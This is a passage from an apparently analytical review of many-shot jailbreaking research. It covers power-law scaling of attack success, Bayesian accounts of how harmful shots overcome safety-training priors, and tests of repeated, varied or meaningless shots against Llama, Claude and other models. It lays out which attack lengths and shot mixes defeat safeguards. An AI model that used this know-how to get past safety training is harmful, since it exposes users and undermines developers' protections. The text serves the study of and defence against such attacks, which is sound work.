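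K did not shift significantly in these experiments either. None of the training methods produced a change that would stop an attacker who could keep adding shots.

However, 30 shots is only three times the longest attack in the training data, and far below the 128 or 205 shots that worked well on Claude 2.0. We can conclude that the trained models would fail at those lengths only if we assume that the line continues. The result may also depend on the training recipe, since *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* reports that a different kind of fine-tuning did flatten the slope on Llama-3.1-8B.

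### The same law on harmless tasks

Anil and colleagues found similar power laws on six sets of questions unrelated to safety, including tests of logic, trivia and common sense. The NLL of the correct answer to the next question fell as they added correctly answered examples to the prompt.

The researchers ran these tests on Anthropic's base model for Claude 2.0, which had not yet gone through post-training, so safety training can't have created the pattern. They take this as some evidence that many-shot jailbreaking uses the same mechanisms as ordinary in-context learning. If so, a developer who flattened the slope for harmful examples might also make the model worse at learning from useful ones.

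The similar curves make a special explanation for jailbreaks less necessary. They don't establish a shared mechanism on their own, because two processes can follow the same kind of curve for different reasons.

In a comparison of five sizes from the Claude 2.0 family, larger models tended to have steeper exponents, so the attack needed fewer shots to reach a given probability of success. This is worrying because larger models can usually do more harm. The pattern doesn't hold for every task. In an older family of models with up to 52 billion parameters, a formula in which size changed only the constant term, and not the exponent, fitted two tests well, one of truthfulness and one of school mathematics. The trend within one company's models also doesn't reliably predict differences between companies, since some larger models from other developers resist the attack better than Llama-3.1-8B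 does.

### How averaging examples can produce a power law

To see why so many tasks might share this pattern, Anil and colleagues analyzed a simplified network built around one *attention head*, a component that gathers information from earlier tokens, weighting some more than others.

Their model generalizes the *induction head*, which continues repeated patterns. If A was followed by B earlier in a text and A has just appeared again, an induction head attends to the earlier B and makes the language model more likely to write B next. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argues that such heads play a major role in in-context learning generally, not only in literal copying.

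In the simplified network, the early layers condense each shot into a vector vᵢ. The attention head then averages these vectors, giving each shot equal weight:

hₙ = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) / n

The later layers receive only this average, hₙ, and the final question. Because the shots are a random sample, hₙ differs somewhat from v, the mean over all possible shots, but it gets closer to v as the attacker adds shots.

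The size of the effect is easiest to see if each vector is just a single number with variance s². The average deviation of hₙ from v is then zero, and the average squared deviation is s²/n. If f(h) is the probability of a harmful answer when the head's output is h, a second-order approximation gives

average f(hₙ) ≈ f(v) + f″(v) · s² / (2n)

Here f″(v) is the curvature of f at v. Deviations above and below v cancel in the first-order term, so the gap between the success rate and its limit shrinks in proportion to 1/n, which is a power law with an exponent of 1. The NLL approaches its own limit the same way, as long as the limiting probability isn't zero.

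The researchers also describe a mechanism that doesn't depend on differences between shots. Every prompt begins with a special start token, and the head gives it some attention. If the start token gets as much attention as one shot, its share with n shots is 1/(n + 1), which is half with one shot and 1% with 99. As n grows, the shots make up more of the head's output, which also produces an exponent of 1.

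These calculations show that a power law can arise from simple averaging, without any feature specific to jailbreaks, but they don't explain the measured exponents. Both mechanisms give an exponent of 1 regardless of model size, whereas larger Claude models often had steeper curves. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* fitted a straight line to the insult data for Llama-3.1-8B and found an exponent well below 0.1, although a straight-line fit underestimates the exponent when K is above zero. Anil and colleagues left testing whether either mechanism operates in real models to later work.

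Studies of other in-context tasks partly support the assumptions. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) examined attention heads that help form a *function vector*, a pattern of activations that represents the task the examples illustrate. The most influential heads attended most strongly to the output of each example, much as assumed in the simplified network.

In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the contributions of separate examples add together. They restricted a model's attention to one example at a time, recorded the vector each example produced, and tried to reconstruct the full prompt's vector as a weighted sum of these vectors. The reconstruction accounted for at least 87.5% of the variation on average. Injecting the reconstructed vector into a prompt with no examples recovered most of the full vector's effect on the model's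 answers.

However, the heads did not weight the examples equally. They tended to favor recent examples and, when some were ambiguous, gave more weight to the clear ones. If a few examples dominate the average, adding more will reduce the noise more slowly than in the simplified network. Wang and colleagues mostly used 3 to 10 examples of simple tasks such as naming a country's capital, with a preliminary check at 20, so their results are weak evidence about prompts with hundreds of harmful exchanges.

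The simplified network also leaves out most of what a real model does. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) treats induction heads and the heads that form function vectors as distinct but somewhat correlated mechanisms, and a real model may use both.

### Average NLL is not a success rate

For a yes-or-no question, the harmful answer is a single word, so its NLL directly gives the probability of that answer. For malicious requests, the researchers summed the NLLs of all the tokens in a much longer answer, and the totals were still in the hundreds at 64 shots. An NLL of 400 corresponds to a probability of about 10^(−174), so Claude 2.0 would never have written that exact text. Yet with 64 shots it complied with more than a third of the deceptive requests. The power law predicts how the total NLL changes, but developers need separate tests to find when the model starts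 to comply.

Averaging over questions can also hide how the model answers most of them. If nine of ten one-word harmful answers have an NLL of 0.1 and the tenth has an NLL of 50, the average is about 5.1. That average would make harmful answers look rare, although the model would give each of the nine about 90% of the time.

The NLL can also keep falling after the success rate stops rising. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) reports this for a harmless task, classifying texts as positive or negative. As examples were added, the models' accuracy soon leveled off, but the probability they assigned to the correct label kept rising. A smooth fall in the NLL of harmful answers therefore doesn't guarantee a matching rise in successful attacks.

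### How far the line can be trusted

Many curves look straight on a log-log plot over a short range, and the tests of targeted training covered only 1 to 30 shots, so a curve other than a power law could also fit the results. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, found that several other formulas fitted data from real models about as well as a power law. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) predicts an S-shaped curve instead.

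Averaging over many requests can produce a power law that no single request follows. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) shows this for a different attack, in which someone tries many variations of a harmful request until one works. If each attempt on one request succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially and therefore faster than any power law. But when enough requests have a tiny p, the chance of failure averaged over all requests follows a power law.

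*Escaping Alignment* (2026) reports a "fake power-law" for repeated attempts on a limited set of requests. The curve followed a power law at first, but after enough attempts the single hardest request dominated the average and the curve became exponential.

These results don't show that Anil and colleagues' power law is an artifact, because repeated attempts are independent of one another, whereas the shots in a many-shot prompt act together. But they are a reason to examine the curves for individual questions before extrapolating the average curve to untested prompt lengths. The power law's fit is good evidence that harmful answers become steadily more likely over the range tested, but weaker evidence that every safeguard of this kind must eventually fail.

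A model's context window limits how many shots an attacker can add. In the invented example, doubling C raised the number of shots needed from 100 to 400. At about 300 tokens per shot, the prompt would grow from 30,000 tokens to 120,000, which would protect a model that accepts only 100,000. Anil and colleagues acknowledge that a higher intercept might be enough for models with a fixed context limit.

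Adding another jailbreak to the shots can undo this protection by lowering the intercept again. If the jailbreak halved C in the example, the attacker would again need only 100 shots. A larger context window would also undo the protection, since a model that accepts a million tokens has room for more than 3,000 shots of this length.

*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* gives a more realistic estimate, projecting that its fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B would start complying with one set of harmful questions at about 256 shots, or 32,000 tokens. That is roughly four times the study's 8,192-token window. But Llama 3.1 can take much longer prompts, as it did in Kim and colleagues' tests, so an attack of that length would fit if the company running the model allowed the longer window.

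## Context as evidence and safety training as a change of prior

Anil and colleagues found that safety training raised the start of the many-shot curve and left its slope almost unchanged. A power law describes this pattern but doesn't explain it. The explanation may be that a model uses its prompt as evidence about what kind of text it is continuing. Each harmful shot would then make a harmful assistant more plausible, and safety training would only make that assistant less plausible before the first shot.

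Statisticians call this kind of updating Bayesian inference. The weight a hypothesis has before any evidence is its *prior*, and its weight afterward is its *posterior*.

### In-context learning as inference

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) starts from the fact that a model has to infer what kind of document it is reading to predict the text well. A Wikipedia biography, for example, usually gives a person's name, nationality and occupation, in that order. If a prompt states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then breaks off after "Marie Curie was", it doesn't read like a real biography, but each part fits a biography better than it fits most other text. The model infers the pattern and continues with "Polish". It had already learned both the fact and the pattern in training, and the examples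 only indicated which pattern to use.

*The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, credits Xie and colleagues as the first to interpret in-context learning as Bayesian inference. They proved that a model's predictions become as accurate as possible as the number of examples grows, under these main assumptions:

- The model has learned the distribution of its training text perfectly.
- Each training document follows one hidden "concept", which controls a simple random process that produces the tokens.
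- The concept behind the prompt is one of those in the training text, with a prior above zero.
- The examples distinguish this concept from every other one clearly enough to outweigh the confusion caused by the prompt's unnatural format.

Real models and real text satisfy these conditions only roughly. To test the theory, Xie and colleagues built GINC, a small artificial dataset in which they controlled the concepts. Networks trained on it learned from examples in the prompt, and more and longer examples made them more accurate. They could do this only when the training data had the concept structure. However, the theory doesn't explain why larger networks learned better from examples even when they were no better at predicting the training text.

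### How many shots overcome a prior

Suppose a model considers only two hypotheses about the assistant in a prompt: that it is a harmful character, H, or a good one, G. If the shots are independent and equally informative, Bayes' theorem gives

posterior odds of H = prior odds of H × (P_H / P_G)^n

where n is the number of shots, P_H is the probability that the harmful character would produce a given shot, and P_G is the same probability for the good character. Taking logarithms gives

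log posterior odds = log prior odds + n · log(P_H / P_G)

Each shot therefore adds the same amount to the log-odds of H, the harmful character. In a hypothetical example, H is three times as likely as the good character to produce each shot, so each shot adds log 3, or about 1.1. If the prior of H is one in a thousand, the log-odds start at −6.9 and reach zero, where the two characters are equally likely, after about 6.3 shots. If the prior is one in a million, it takes about 12.6.

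Making the harmful character a thousand times less plausible means the attacker needs only 6.3 more shots. The harmful character's probability also rises quickly near the tipping point. With the one-in-a-thousand prior, ten shots make it about 98% likely.

Under these assumptions, safety training could stop the attack completely only by reducing the prior to zero or making the shots no more likely from H than from G.

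### A theorem about long prompts

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, used similar reasoning to prove that a long enough prompt can bring out any behavior that has some weight in the model. They treat the model's output as a mixture of a badly behaved component and a well-behaved one:

P = w · P_bad + (1 − w) · P_good

Here w is the weight of the bad component before the model reads a prompt. The theorem assumes that w is above zero, however small, that the bad component behaves badly on average after every possible prompt, and that the two components remain distinguishable. The last assumption means that each new sentence written by the bad component has a higher log-probability under that component than under the good one, on average by more than a fixed amount d.

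Wolf and colleagues score behavior from −1 to +1, and the bad component's average score never rises above some negative limit. They prove that a prompt of the following length brings the whole model's average score to within ε of that limit or below it:

length in sentences = (1/d) · (log(1/w) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

If w is one in a million, ε is 0.1 and d is 5, the formula gives about 3.5 sentences. The prompt in the proof is text sampled from the bad component.

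They extended the result to some common safeguards. A fixed instruction to behave well, placed before the attacker's text, lengthens the prompt the attacker needs roughly in proportion to the instruction's length. Generating several answers and keeping the best-behaved one adds only the logarithm of the number of answers, divided by d, to the required prompt length. In a conversation, the model's good replies count as evidence for the good component, so the attacker has to write more.

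The theorem doesn't prove that any particular model contains such a bad component. The second assumption is hard to satisfy, because many characters who behave badly in one situation would behave well in another. The proof also allows prompts of any length, whereas a real model's context window is limited.

They tested the idea on Llama 2 13B chat, with agreeableness as the behavior. Nobody knows how to extract a real model's components, so they fine-tuned a copy of the model to be disagreeable and used it to represent the bad component. About three sentences of the copy's text were enough to shift the original model, close to the length they estimated from the theory. The experiment is a useful illustration, but a copy trained to be disagreeable may not resemble anything in the original model.

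The estimated d was about five times higher for the chat model than for its base model. Wolf and colleagues therefore conjecture that reinforcement learning from human feedback makes bad behavior rarer but also easier to distinguish from good behavior, so each bad sentence is stronger evidence. In their formula, reducing w from one in a thousand to one in a million doubles log(1/w), but a fivefold rise in d would more than cancel this. Anil and colleagues found nearly constant slopes and so no such effect, though they studied different models and behaviors.

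### From the odds to a curve

The posterior odds show which character the model should expect, but a tester observes its answers. Arora and colleagues derived a formula for the probability of the next answer. With two characters, the harmful one has posterior weight

ρ_H · P_H^n / (ρ_H · P_H^n + ρ_G · P_G^n)

where ρ_H and ρ_G are the priors. Multiplying this weight by P_H, and the good character's weight by P_G, then adding the two, gives

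P(harmful answer after n shots) = (ρ_H · P_H^(n+1) + ρ_G · P_G^(n+1)) / (ρ_H · P_H^n + ρ_G · P_G^n)

If the harmful character gives the bad answer to a yes-or-no question 90% of the time and the good character gives it 30% of the time, the ratio is again 3 to 1. With a prior of one in a thousand on the harmful character, the model gives the bad answer 30% of the time at first, 60% after 6.3 shots, and close to 90% after many more. Lowering the prior ρ_H delays the rise but leaves the ceiling at 90%, because only a change in P_H would lower the ceiling.

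Real models usually need far more than six or twelve shots. Arora and colleagues account for this by multiplying n by an *efficiency coefficient*, K (unrelated to the K in the power law). They include it partly because a shot contains many tokens and some shots are more informative than others. With a coefficient of 0.05, the 6.3 and 12.6 shots in the invented example become about 126 and 252. The theory doesn't supply the coefficient, so researchers have to fit it to the data. The coefficient makes the formula more realistic, but also makes it easier to fit to a model that isn't Bayesian.

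### What post-training changed

Arora and colleagues first tested their law on small models trained on a version of GINC with five equally common sources. The fitted priors were roughly equal, as they should be. When they fitted each formula to the first 5% of the curve and predicted the rest, the Bayesian law had an average error of 4.9% of the mean, compared with 6.2% for the power law. But when they used the first 10% of the curve instead, the power law did better on the three largest models.

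They then fine-tuned the models on text from only one source, as a simple version of training a model toward one kind of behavior. A small amount of supervised fine-tuning greatly reduced the models' priors for the other four sources but hardly changed how well they predicted each source once they had identified it. More fine-tuning made those predictions worse too. Larger models needed more fine-tuning before their priors shifted.

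Direct preference optimization changed more than the priors. It altered the model's predictions for all five sources and made the model worse at predicting even the preferred one. All the formulas fitted less well as this training continued. The idea that post-training changes only the prior is therefore most accurate for light supervised fine-tuning.

Arora and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B Base with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the same model before and after post-training. They used three sets of personality questions and a set of many-shot prompts that paired HarmBench requests with harmful answers from an open model that had no safety training. The Instruct model had a lower fitted prior for harmful behavior in all four cases, but with enough shots the posterior still approached 1. The researchers conclude that post-training "merely" changes the prior and leaves the model's knowledge of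 the behavior intact.

That conclusion looks too simple given their other fitted numbers. In this table, the ceiling is the fitted probability of the target answer once the model has fully identified the behavior. The ranges for the personality traits cover both the trait and its opposite.

| Behavior | Efficiency, Base | Efficiency, Instruct | Ceiling, Base | Ceiling, Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
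| Harmful requests | 0.015 | 0.035 | 0.85 | 0.39 |
| Machiavellianism | 0.160 | 0.067 | 0.61–0.62 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Narcissism | 0.109 | 0.026 | 0.53–0.62 | 0.98–1.00 |
| Psychopathy | 0.155 | 0.064 | 0.61–0.63 | 0.99–1.00 |

For the personality traits, efficiency fell by more than half. Each shot may still have had at least as much effect, because the evidence in a shot depends on efficiency multiplied by log(P_H / P_G), and post-training may have increased that logarithm.

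The lower ceiling for harmful requests is a more serious problem for the conclusion. According to the fitted law, the Instruct model would give the harmful answer only 39% of the time even if it assigned 100% probability to harmful behavior being called for. However, the researchers measured only the probability of a fixed opening phrase, so the model might have complied with different wording. Either way, the comparison shows that post-training lowered the prior without preventing the attack, but it doesn't rule out other changes.

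### Predicting the tipping point

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, by Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, combines shots and steering in one equation. The authors posit that shots supply evidence, whereas activation steering changes the prior. The log-odds of the target behavior are

log-odds = a·m + b + γ · N^(1−α)

N is the number of shots, and γ sets how much evidence they provide. Before any shots or steering, the log-odds are b. The strength of the steering is m, and a is how much one unit of steering moves the odds. The exponent α reduces the weight of later shots. If α is zero, every shot counts equally, as in the invented example with the 3-to-1 ratio. If α is 0.5, an attacker needs four times as many shots to double the evidence.

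Bigelow and colleagues added the discount to match the power laws that earlier studies had measured. It doesn't follow from Bayes' theorem, which gives equal weight to independent, equally informative shots.

The behavior becomes more likely than not when the log-odds pass zero. Solving for N gives the tipping point:

N* = (−(a·m + b) / γ)^(1/(1−α))

Suppose there is no steering and that b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5. The model reaches the tipping point when √N = 6, which takes 36 shots. If safety training lowers b to −9, it takes 81 shots.

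A value of −6 corresponds to a prior of about one in 400, and −9 to about one in 8,100. This twentyfold reduction raises the tipping point by 45 shots. If every shot counted equally, the tipping point would rise only from 6 shots to 9. A low prior protects much better when later shots count for less, though an attacker who can fit enough shots in the prompt can still overcome it.

Converting the log-odds back into probabilities gives an S-shaped curve. In the 36-shot example, the probability of the behavior is about 5% with 9 shots, 27% with 25, 50% with 36 and 73% with 49. Steering can shift the whole curve. Adding 3 to the log-odds lowers the tipping point from 36 shots to 9, and subtracting 3 raises it to 81.

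Bigelow and colleagues tested the equation mainly on Llama 3.1 8B, with up to 128 shots. They used yes-or-no questions for five personas: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism, and the belief that life has no meaning. They fitted the equation at some steering strengths and used it to predict the model's answers at others. Predicted and actual probabilities correlated at 0.98, and predicted and actual tipping points at 0.97.

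Two other small models gave similar results. For Qwen 2.5 7B the correlations were 0.98 for probabilities and 0.91 for tipping points, and for Gemma 2 9B both were 0.97. The larger Llama 3.1 70B also followed the equation closely (0.98), but needed only a few examples to adopt a persona. The equation also fit a task without personas, in which the model had to learn swapped sentiment labels for financial news (0.96).

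These are impressive fits for an equation with four adjustable numbers. However, the held-out data came from steering strengths the researchers hadn't used for fitting, not from longer prompts or new personas. Predicting behavior at 128 shots from a test with eight shots is harder. The equation also fits average behavior better than individual responses, so it may not predict when a particular attack will work.

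When Bigelow and colleagues steered too strongly, the models' answers moved toward chance, and steering had no clear effect in one model, Phi-4-mini. The equation predicts a switch between two answers, but a dangerous request has many possible answers of varying usefulness.

### Whether models really are Bayesian

A good fit is weak evidence for the Bayesian explanation if other formulas fit equally well. Across seven post-trained models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, Arora and colleagues found an average error of 0.163 for their Bayesian law, 0.168 for the power law and 0.164 for the bounded power law. An S-shaped curve with no Bayesian derivation had the lowest error, 0.160. Most differences between the formulas were not statistically significant. On HarmBench, every formula fitted some models very badly. For Gemma 2B, the typical error was larger than the average probability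 the formulas were meant to predict.

Arora and colleagues accept that their results show only that a Bayesian interpretation is compatible with what language models do, not that the models are Bayesian learners. But they argue that the simplified attention network Anil and colleagues used to explain the power law must be missing the real mechanism, because it doesn't predict a curve that levels off at both ends. The gaps between the average errors seem too small to support such a firm conclusion.

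A more direct test is to look for behavior that no Bayesian learner would show. Suppose a model sees 50 flips of a biased coin and predicts the next one. If it first generates 25 more flips itself, its prediction may change in any one case, but it shouldn't change on average, because the generated flips contain no information about the coin. This is called the *martingale property*, and any Bayesian learner must have it when the order of the data doesn't matter.

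Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, checked this property in Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and several GPT models. When the models generated 25 coin flips, most stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian learner, with GPT-4 the main exception. Violations were more frequent when they generated 100. In a test with numbers drawn from a bell curve, all the models shown except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed a test with invented patient records. Some models' uncertainty also fell too slowly as they saw more data.

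Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. Their results are evidence against exact Bayesian inference, but weaker evidence about many-shot jailbreaking. Many of the failures occurred when the model had to generate a long series of its own examples, whereas in a many-shot jailbreak the attacker supplies them. The tests also used small artificial datasets and models that are now old.

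Sensitivity to shot order is a harder objection to dismiss. In the simple Bayesian formula, the order of the shots has no effect. But Wang and colleagues found that attention heads tend to favor recent examples, and order mattered even for the networks that Xie and colleagues trained on GINC.

Some researchers use the Bayesian account as an approximation and try to correct for its failures. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) assumes Bayesian behavior to estimate a model's uncertainty, but encourages predictions that don't depend on the order of the examples and filters out generated data that breaks the assumption. Similar caution makes sense for jailbreaks, where a fitted prior can usefully summarize how a model responds to shots even if the network stores no such number.

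### Images and newer models

In *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026) extended the account to models that accept images as well as text. They describe a model as having a safe mode and a harmful mode. Harmful examples add to the log-odds of the harmful mode, and harmless ones subtract from them. Each mode has its own chance of producing a harmful answer, so the jailbreak's success rate can level off well below 100%.

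They tested five open models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5. With text prompts, 12 harmful examples raised the attack's success rate from 10.8% to 46.9% on GPT-5.4 and from 19.3% to 50.5% on Gemini 3.5. Developers had reportedly hardened frontier models against a few plainly harmful examples, but these attacks also altered the text or images to make the examples more effective, so the figures don't show how well plain examples would work.

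The mixed prompts are a more interesting test of the theory because they contain evidence for both modes. When only two of the eight text examples were harmful, the attack on GPT-5.4 succeeded 12.2% of the time, barely more than with no examples. When all eight were harmful, it succeeded 35.7% of the time. The six harmless examples seem to have canceled most of the effect of the two harmful ones, as the theory predicts.

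Harmful examples also worked better when they came from more categories. On GPT-5.4, the success rate rose from 26.2% with one category to 41.9% with eight. Zhang and colleagues explain this by treating similar examples as partly redundant evidence. Redundancy could also explain why later examples count for less in Bigelow and colleagues' equation. On GPT-5.4, the first four text examples raised the success rate by about 18 percentage points, and the next eight together added about the same amount. A ceiling on the success rate could also produce that pattern, so these figures don't distinguish between the two explanations.

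To check whether two modes are enough, Zhang and colleagues collected internal activations from Qwen3-VL-8B under different sets of examples and grouped them statistically. Two groups fit the data better than one, three or four, after a penalty for complexity. But the prompts differed in how harmful their examples were, which alone could have split the activations into two groups.

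## Do many-shot prompts revive old behavior or teach new behavior?

The Bayesian account assumes that the harmful character already has a prior above zero in the model and that the shots only make it more likely. If so, a many-shot jailbreak shows that safety training suppressed the harmful behavior without removing it. Alternatively, the model may have learned the behavior from the shots.

A harmful answer to a many-shot prompt is evidence of suppression only if the prompt revived a behavior the model already had. Under the *revival* hypothesis, the weights already contain what a harmful answer needs, including the knowledge and the tendency to share it, and the model uses the shots only to identify which of its existing behaviors fits the prompt. Under the *new learning* hypothesis, the shots supply something the weights lacked, such as facts or the rule that connects a request to a reply.

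The two hypotheses lead to different predictions about what happens when researchers alter the shots:

| Change to the shots | Prediction from revival | Prediction from new learning |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | Little harm, if the examples still show what kind of behavior is wanted | The model copies the errors |
| Topics unrelated to the request | Still work, if they point to the same behavior | Work only as far as the rule carries over |
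| One shot repeated many times | May work, since a copy points to the same behavior | Adds little, since a copy contains nothing new |
| A task or facts absent from training | Fail | Can succeed |

The last row separates the hypotheses most sharply. The other three are matters of degree, and a model could also do some of both.

### Recognizing a task and learning one

Researchers first studied this question with harmless classification tasks. A prompt might contain 16 film reviews, each labeled positive or negative, followed by one for the model to label. If the examples teach the model how to label reviews, wrong labels should ruin its performance.

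Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, replaced the correct labels in the prompt's examples with random ones on 26 datasets. Scores fell by only 0 to 5 percentage points across six language models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters. In some cases, labels that were always wrong preserved more than 90% of the benefit of having examples. Adding more examples made little difference after the first eight.

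Other features of the examples mattered more. Replacing the texts with unrelated sentences usually lowered scores by 3 to 16 points. Using random English words as labels lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the model had to produce the label itself. The models seem to have used the examples mainly as a guide to the kind of text and answers involved, and relied on pre-training for the rest.

In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) divided in-context learning into two abilities. *Task recognition* is identifying a familiar task from the examples and applying what the model already knows about it. *Task learning* is picking up a new connection between inputs and labels. When labels are assigned to the examples at random, the model can use only recognition. To isolate learning, the researchers replaced each label with an arbitrary number, letter or symbol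 and removed every description of the task.

Even small models showed recognition. With eight examples, the smallest GPT-3 model scored about 10 points above chance with random labels, and using larger models or more examples improved this score only slightly. Learning was weak in small models but improved with model size and the number of examples. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 model did as well with arbitrary labels as with real ones.

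Swapping the labels on a prompt's examples brings the two abilities into conflict. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) swapped the positive and negative labels on texts, then scored models against the true labels. A model scores above 50% if it relies on prior knowledge and below 50% if it learns the swap. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with normal labels to 22.5% with swapped ones, while small models' scores changed little.

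Post-training could make the swap harder to learn. The accuracy of Google's PaLM base models fell as low as 31%, but the versions fine-tuned to follow instructions never dropped clearly below chance. This doesn't hold for every model, since text-davinci-002 learned the swap despite its instruction training. Prior knowledge usually keeps some influence even in long prompts. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* reports that models usually did significantly worse with swapped labels than with normal ones, even with as many examples as fit in their context windows.

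*Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (Yang, Cho and Inoue, 2025) traced the two abilities to partly separate attention heads. It ranked the heads in Llama 3 8B by their contribution to each ability. Disabling the top 3% of recognition heads cut the share of answers that were valid labels from nearly 100% to about 20%. Disabling the top 3% of learning heads left most answers valid but lowered accuracy by about 30%. The recognition heads were similar from task to task, while the learning heads varied widely.

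That study uses "recognition" more narrowly, to mean only finding the set of possible labels. A jailbreak has no such set because the answer is free text. When Yang and colleagues had the model write film reviews with a requested sentiment, injecting the learning heads' output helped more than injecting the recognition heads' output. Classification tests may therefore understate how much a model learns from examples of harmful answers.

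Other studies suggest that much apparent learning is recognition or recall. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) proved in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning* that a model can learn a task efficiently from examples if its pre-training text is a mixture of hidden tasks. They conclude that in this setting the model mostly identifies the task rather than learning it. This setup comes close to assuming revival, since the task is already in the mixture.

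Golchin, Surdeanu and colleagues (2024), in *Memorization in In-Context Learning*, found that examples in a prompt often bring out memorized training data. When the examples improved a model's performance, the improvement correlated very strongly with the amount of memorized text that surfaced. Memorization can't fully explain how examples help, because the models Pan and colleagues tested could use labels assigned at random for each prompt. But after large-scale tests that tried to account for memorization, de Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, concluded that in-context learning generalizes poorly to unseen tasks.

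### What the shots could be teaching in a jailbreak

In a jailbreak, the familiar task would be to answer whatever the user asks. Chat models already do this with harmless requests, so the shots may only need to show that harmful requests are answered too in this conversation.

The best evidence for revival comes from Anil and colleagues, who found that shots on other topics worked about as well on deceptive requests as shots on deception. Examples about drugs or violence don't explain how to run a disinformation campaign, so most of what the model wrote about it must have been knowledge already in its weights, which the shots revived.

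The varied shots may not have revived willingness in the same way. They could have pointed to a compliant assistant that the model already knew how to play, or they could have taught the model a rule that every question gets an answer, much as Pan and colleagues' models learned arbitrary labels. Variety should help in both cases, because it suggests that the assistant doesn't merely have one bad habit and shows that the rule applies widely.

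The failure of narrow shots is harder to explain as simple revival. Examples of discrimination didn't bring out harmful answers to deceptive requests, but they should have if safety training had suppressed a single harmful assistant. The model may have learned many separate harmful characters, so that examples of a bigot don't bring out a con artist. Or it may learn a rule that covers only the kind of request in the examples. Because this result comes from one pair of topics, it limits the case for revival more than it supports either alternative.

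Recognition in Min and Pan's experiments improved little after a handful of examples, whereas harmful answers from Claude 2.0 became more common up to 205 shots. This difference could also be a sign of new learning, but safety training could explain it too. Nobody had trained the earlier models in Min and Pan's experiments to avoid labeling film reviews. If safety training makes compliance very implausible, a model may need far more evidence to recognize that the prompt calls for it. Insults, which seem to meet less resistance, took only about eight shots.

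A more direct test would be to put wrong answers in the shots. If the shots only indicate that the assistant complies, useless or incorrect answers should work nearly as well as accurate ones, and the model's final answer should still be accurate. If the model learns how to answer from the shots, it should repeat their mistakes. A judge that checks only for refusal would miss this difference.

### Narrow examples and broad misbehavior

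Emergent misalignment can also help distinguish the hypotheses. If narrow bad examples lead to a quite different kind of bad behavior, the model can't have learned all of that behavior from the examples.

Fine-tuning can revive old behavior. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers generated 6,000 user requests in each of several domains and paired them with incorrect advice. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on any of these datasets caused broad misalignment, and more of it than fine-tuning on insecure code. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong advice. Each dataset contained bad answers in only one domain, so the model must have drawn on something it already had to misbehave in others.

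The equivalent test for prompts would fill the context with bad advice on one subject and then ask about something unrelated. If the model misbehaved there too, that would be evidence that the prompt had revived old behavior. If it gave bad advice only on the original subject, it could have learned a local rule or recognized a character who misbehaves only on that subject. Discriminatory examples failed to make the model comply with deceptive requests, which suggests that the effect of narrow examples doesn't always spread in context. But those requests asked for forbidden help, and a model might refuse such help while still giving worse or more hostile answers to ordinary questions.

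The fine-tuning results can't replace this test. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, and it can generalize differently from in-context learning even when the examples are the same.

### Repeated and meaningless shots

Kim and colleagues found that harmless or meaningless text can work as well as harmful shots on Llama models, which is a problem for both hypotheses. They also tried filling the context with a single repeated exchange.

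On the Llama models, this worked consistently better than hundreds of different harmful exchanges, and repeating a harmless exchange was particularly effective. The Qwen models were more resistant to both repetition and meaningless text. Comparisons of prompts with the same length but different numbers of shots showed that success depended mainly on length.

Repeating a harmless exchange hundreds of times can't teach a model how to commit a crime, so the content of the harmful answers must have come from the model's weights. This counts against the view that the prompt teaches new behavior. However, a harmless exchange also isn't evidence that the assistant is harmful, so repeating it shouldn't revive harmful behavior in the way the Bayesian account describes.

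The role-play instruction at the start of these prompts may explain the result, since it specified the behavior before any filler appeared. The filler may then have weakened the model's resistance to that instruction. This would still be revival, but the persona prompt would be causing the effect usually credited to the shots. Running the repetition tests with a neutral instruction would show how much the repeated exchanges contribute.

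In a separate comparison, Kim and colleagues found that the negative log-likelihood of harmful answers from Llama-3.1-8B fell steadily as they added shots, while the success rate stayed close to zero at most lengths. The model may have learned the wording and layout of the harmful answers without becoming much more willing to give them. This could also explain part of the fall in Anil and colleagues' curves. Models probably learn some new style from every many-shot prompt, but this kind of learning doesn't matter for safety.

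### Context as temporary fine-tuning

Chen and colleagues propose that a many-shot prompt acts like brief harmful fine-tuning whose effects end with the conversation. They increased the number of shots from 1 to 16 in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B and tracked each model's internal representation of a fixed harmful request on a two-dimensional map built from separate harmful and harmless prompts. With one shot, the request was among the harmful prompts. It moved steadily as they added shots, and with 16 it was entirely among the harmless ones.

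To explain this, they treat each shot as a small training step. They suppose that reading N shots has the same effect on the model's activations as changing its weights, θ, to

θ − (η/N) · (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N)

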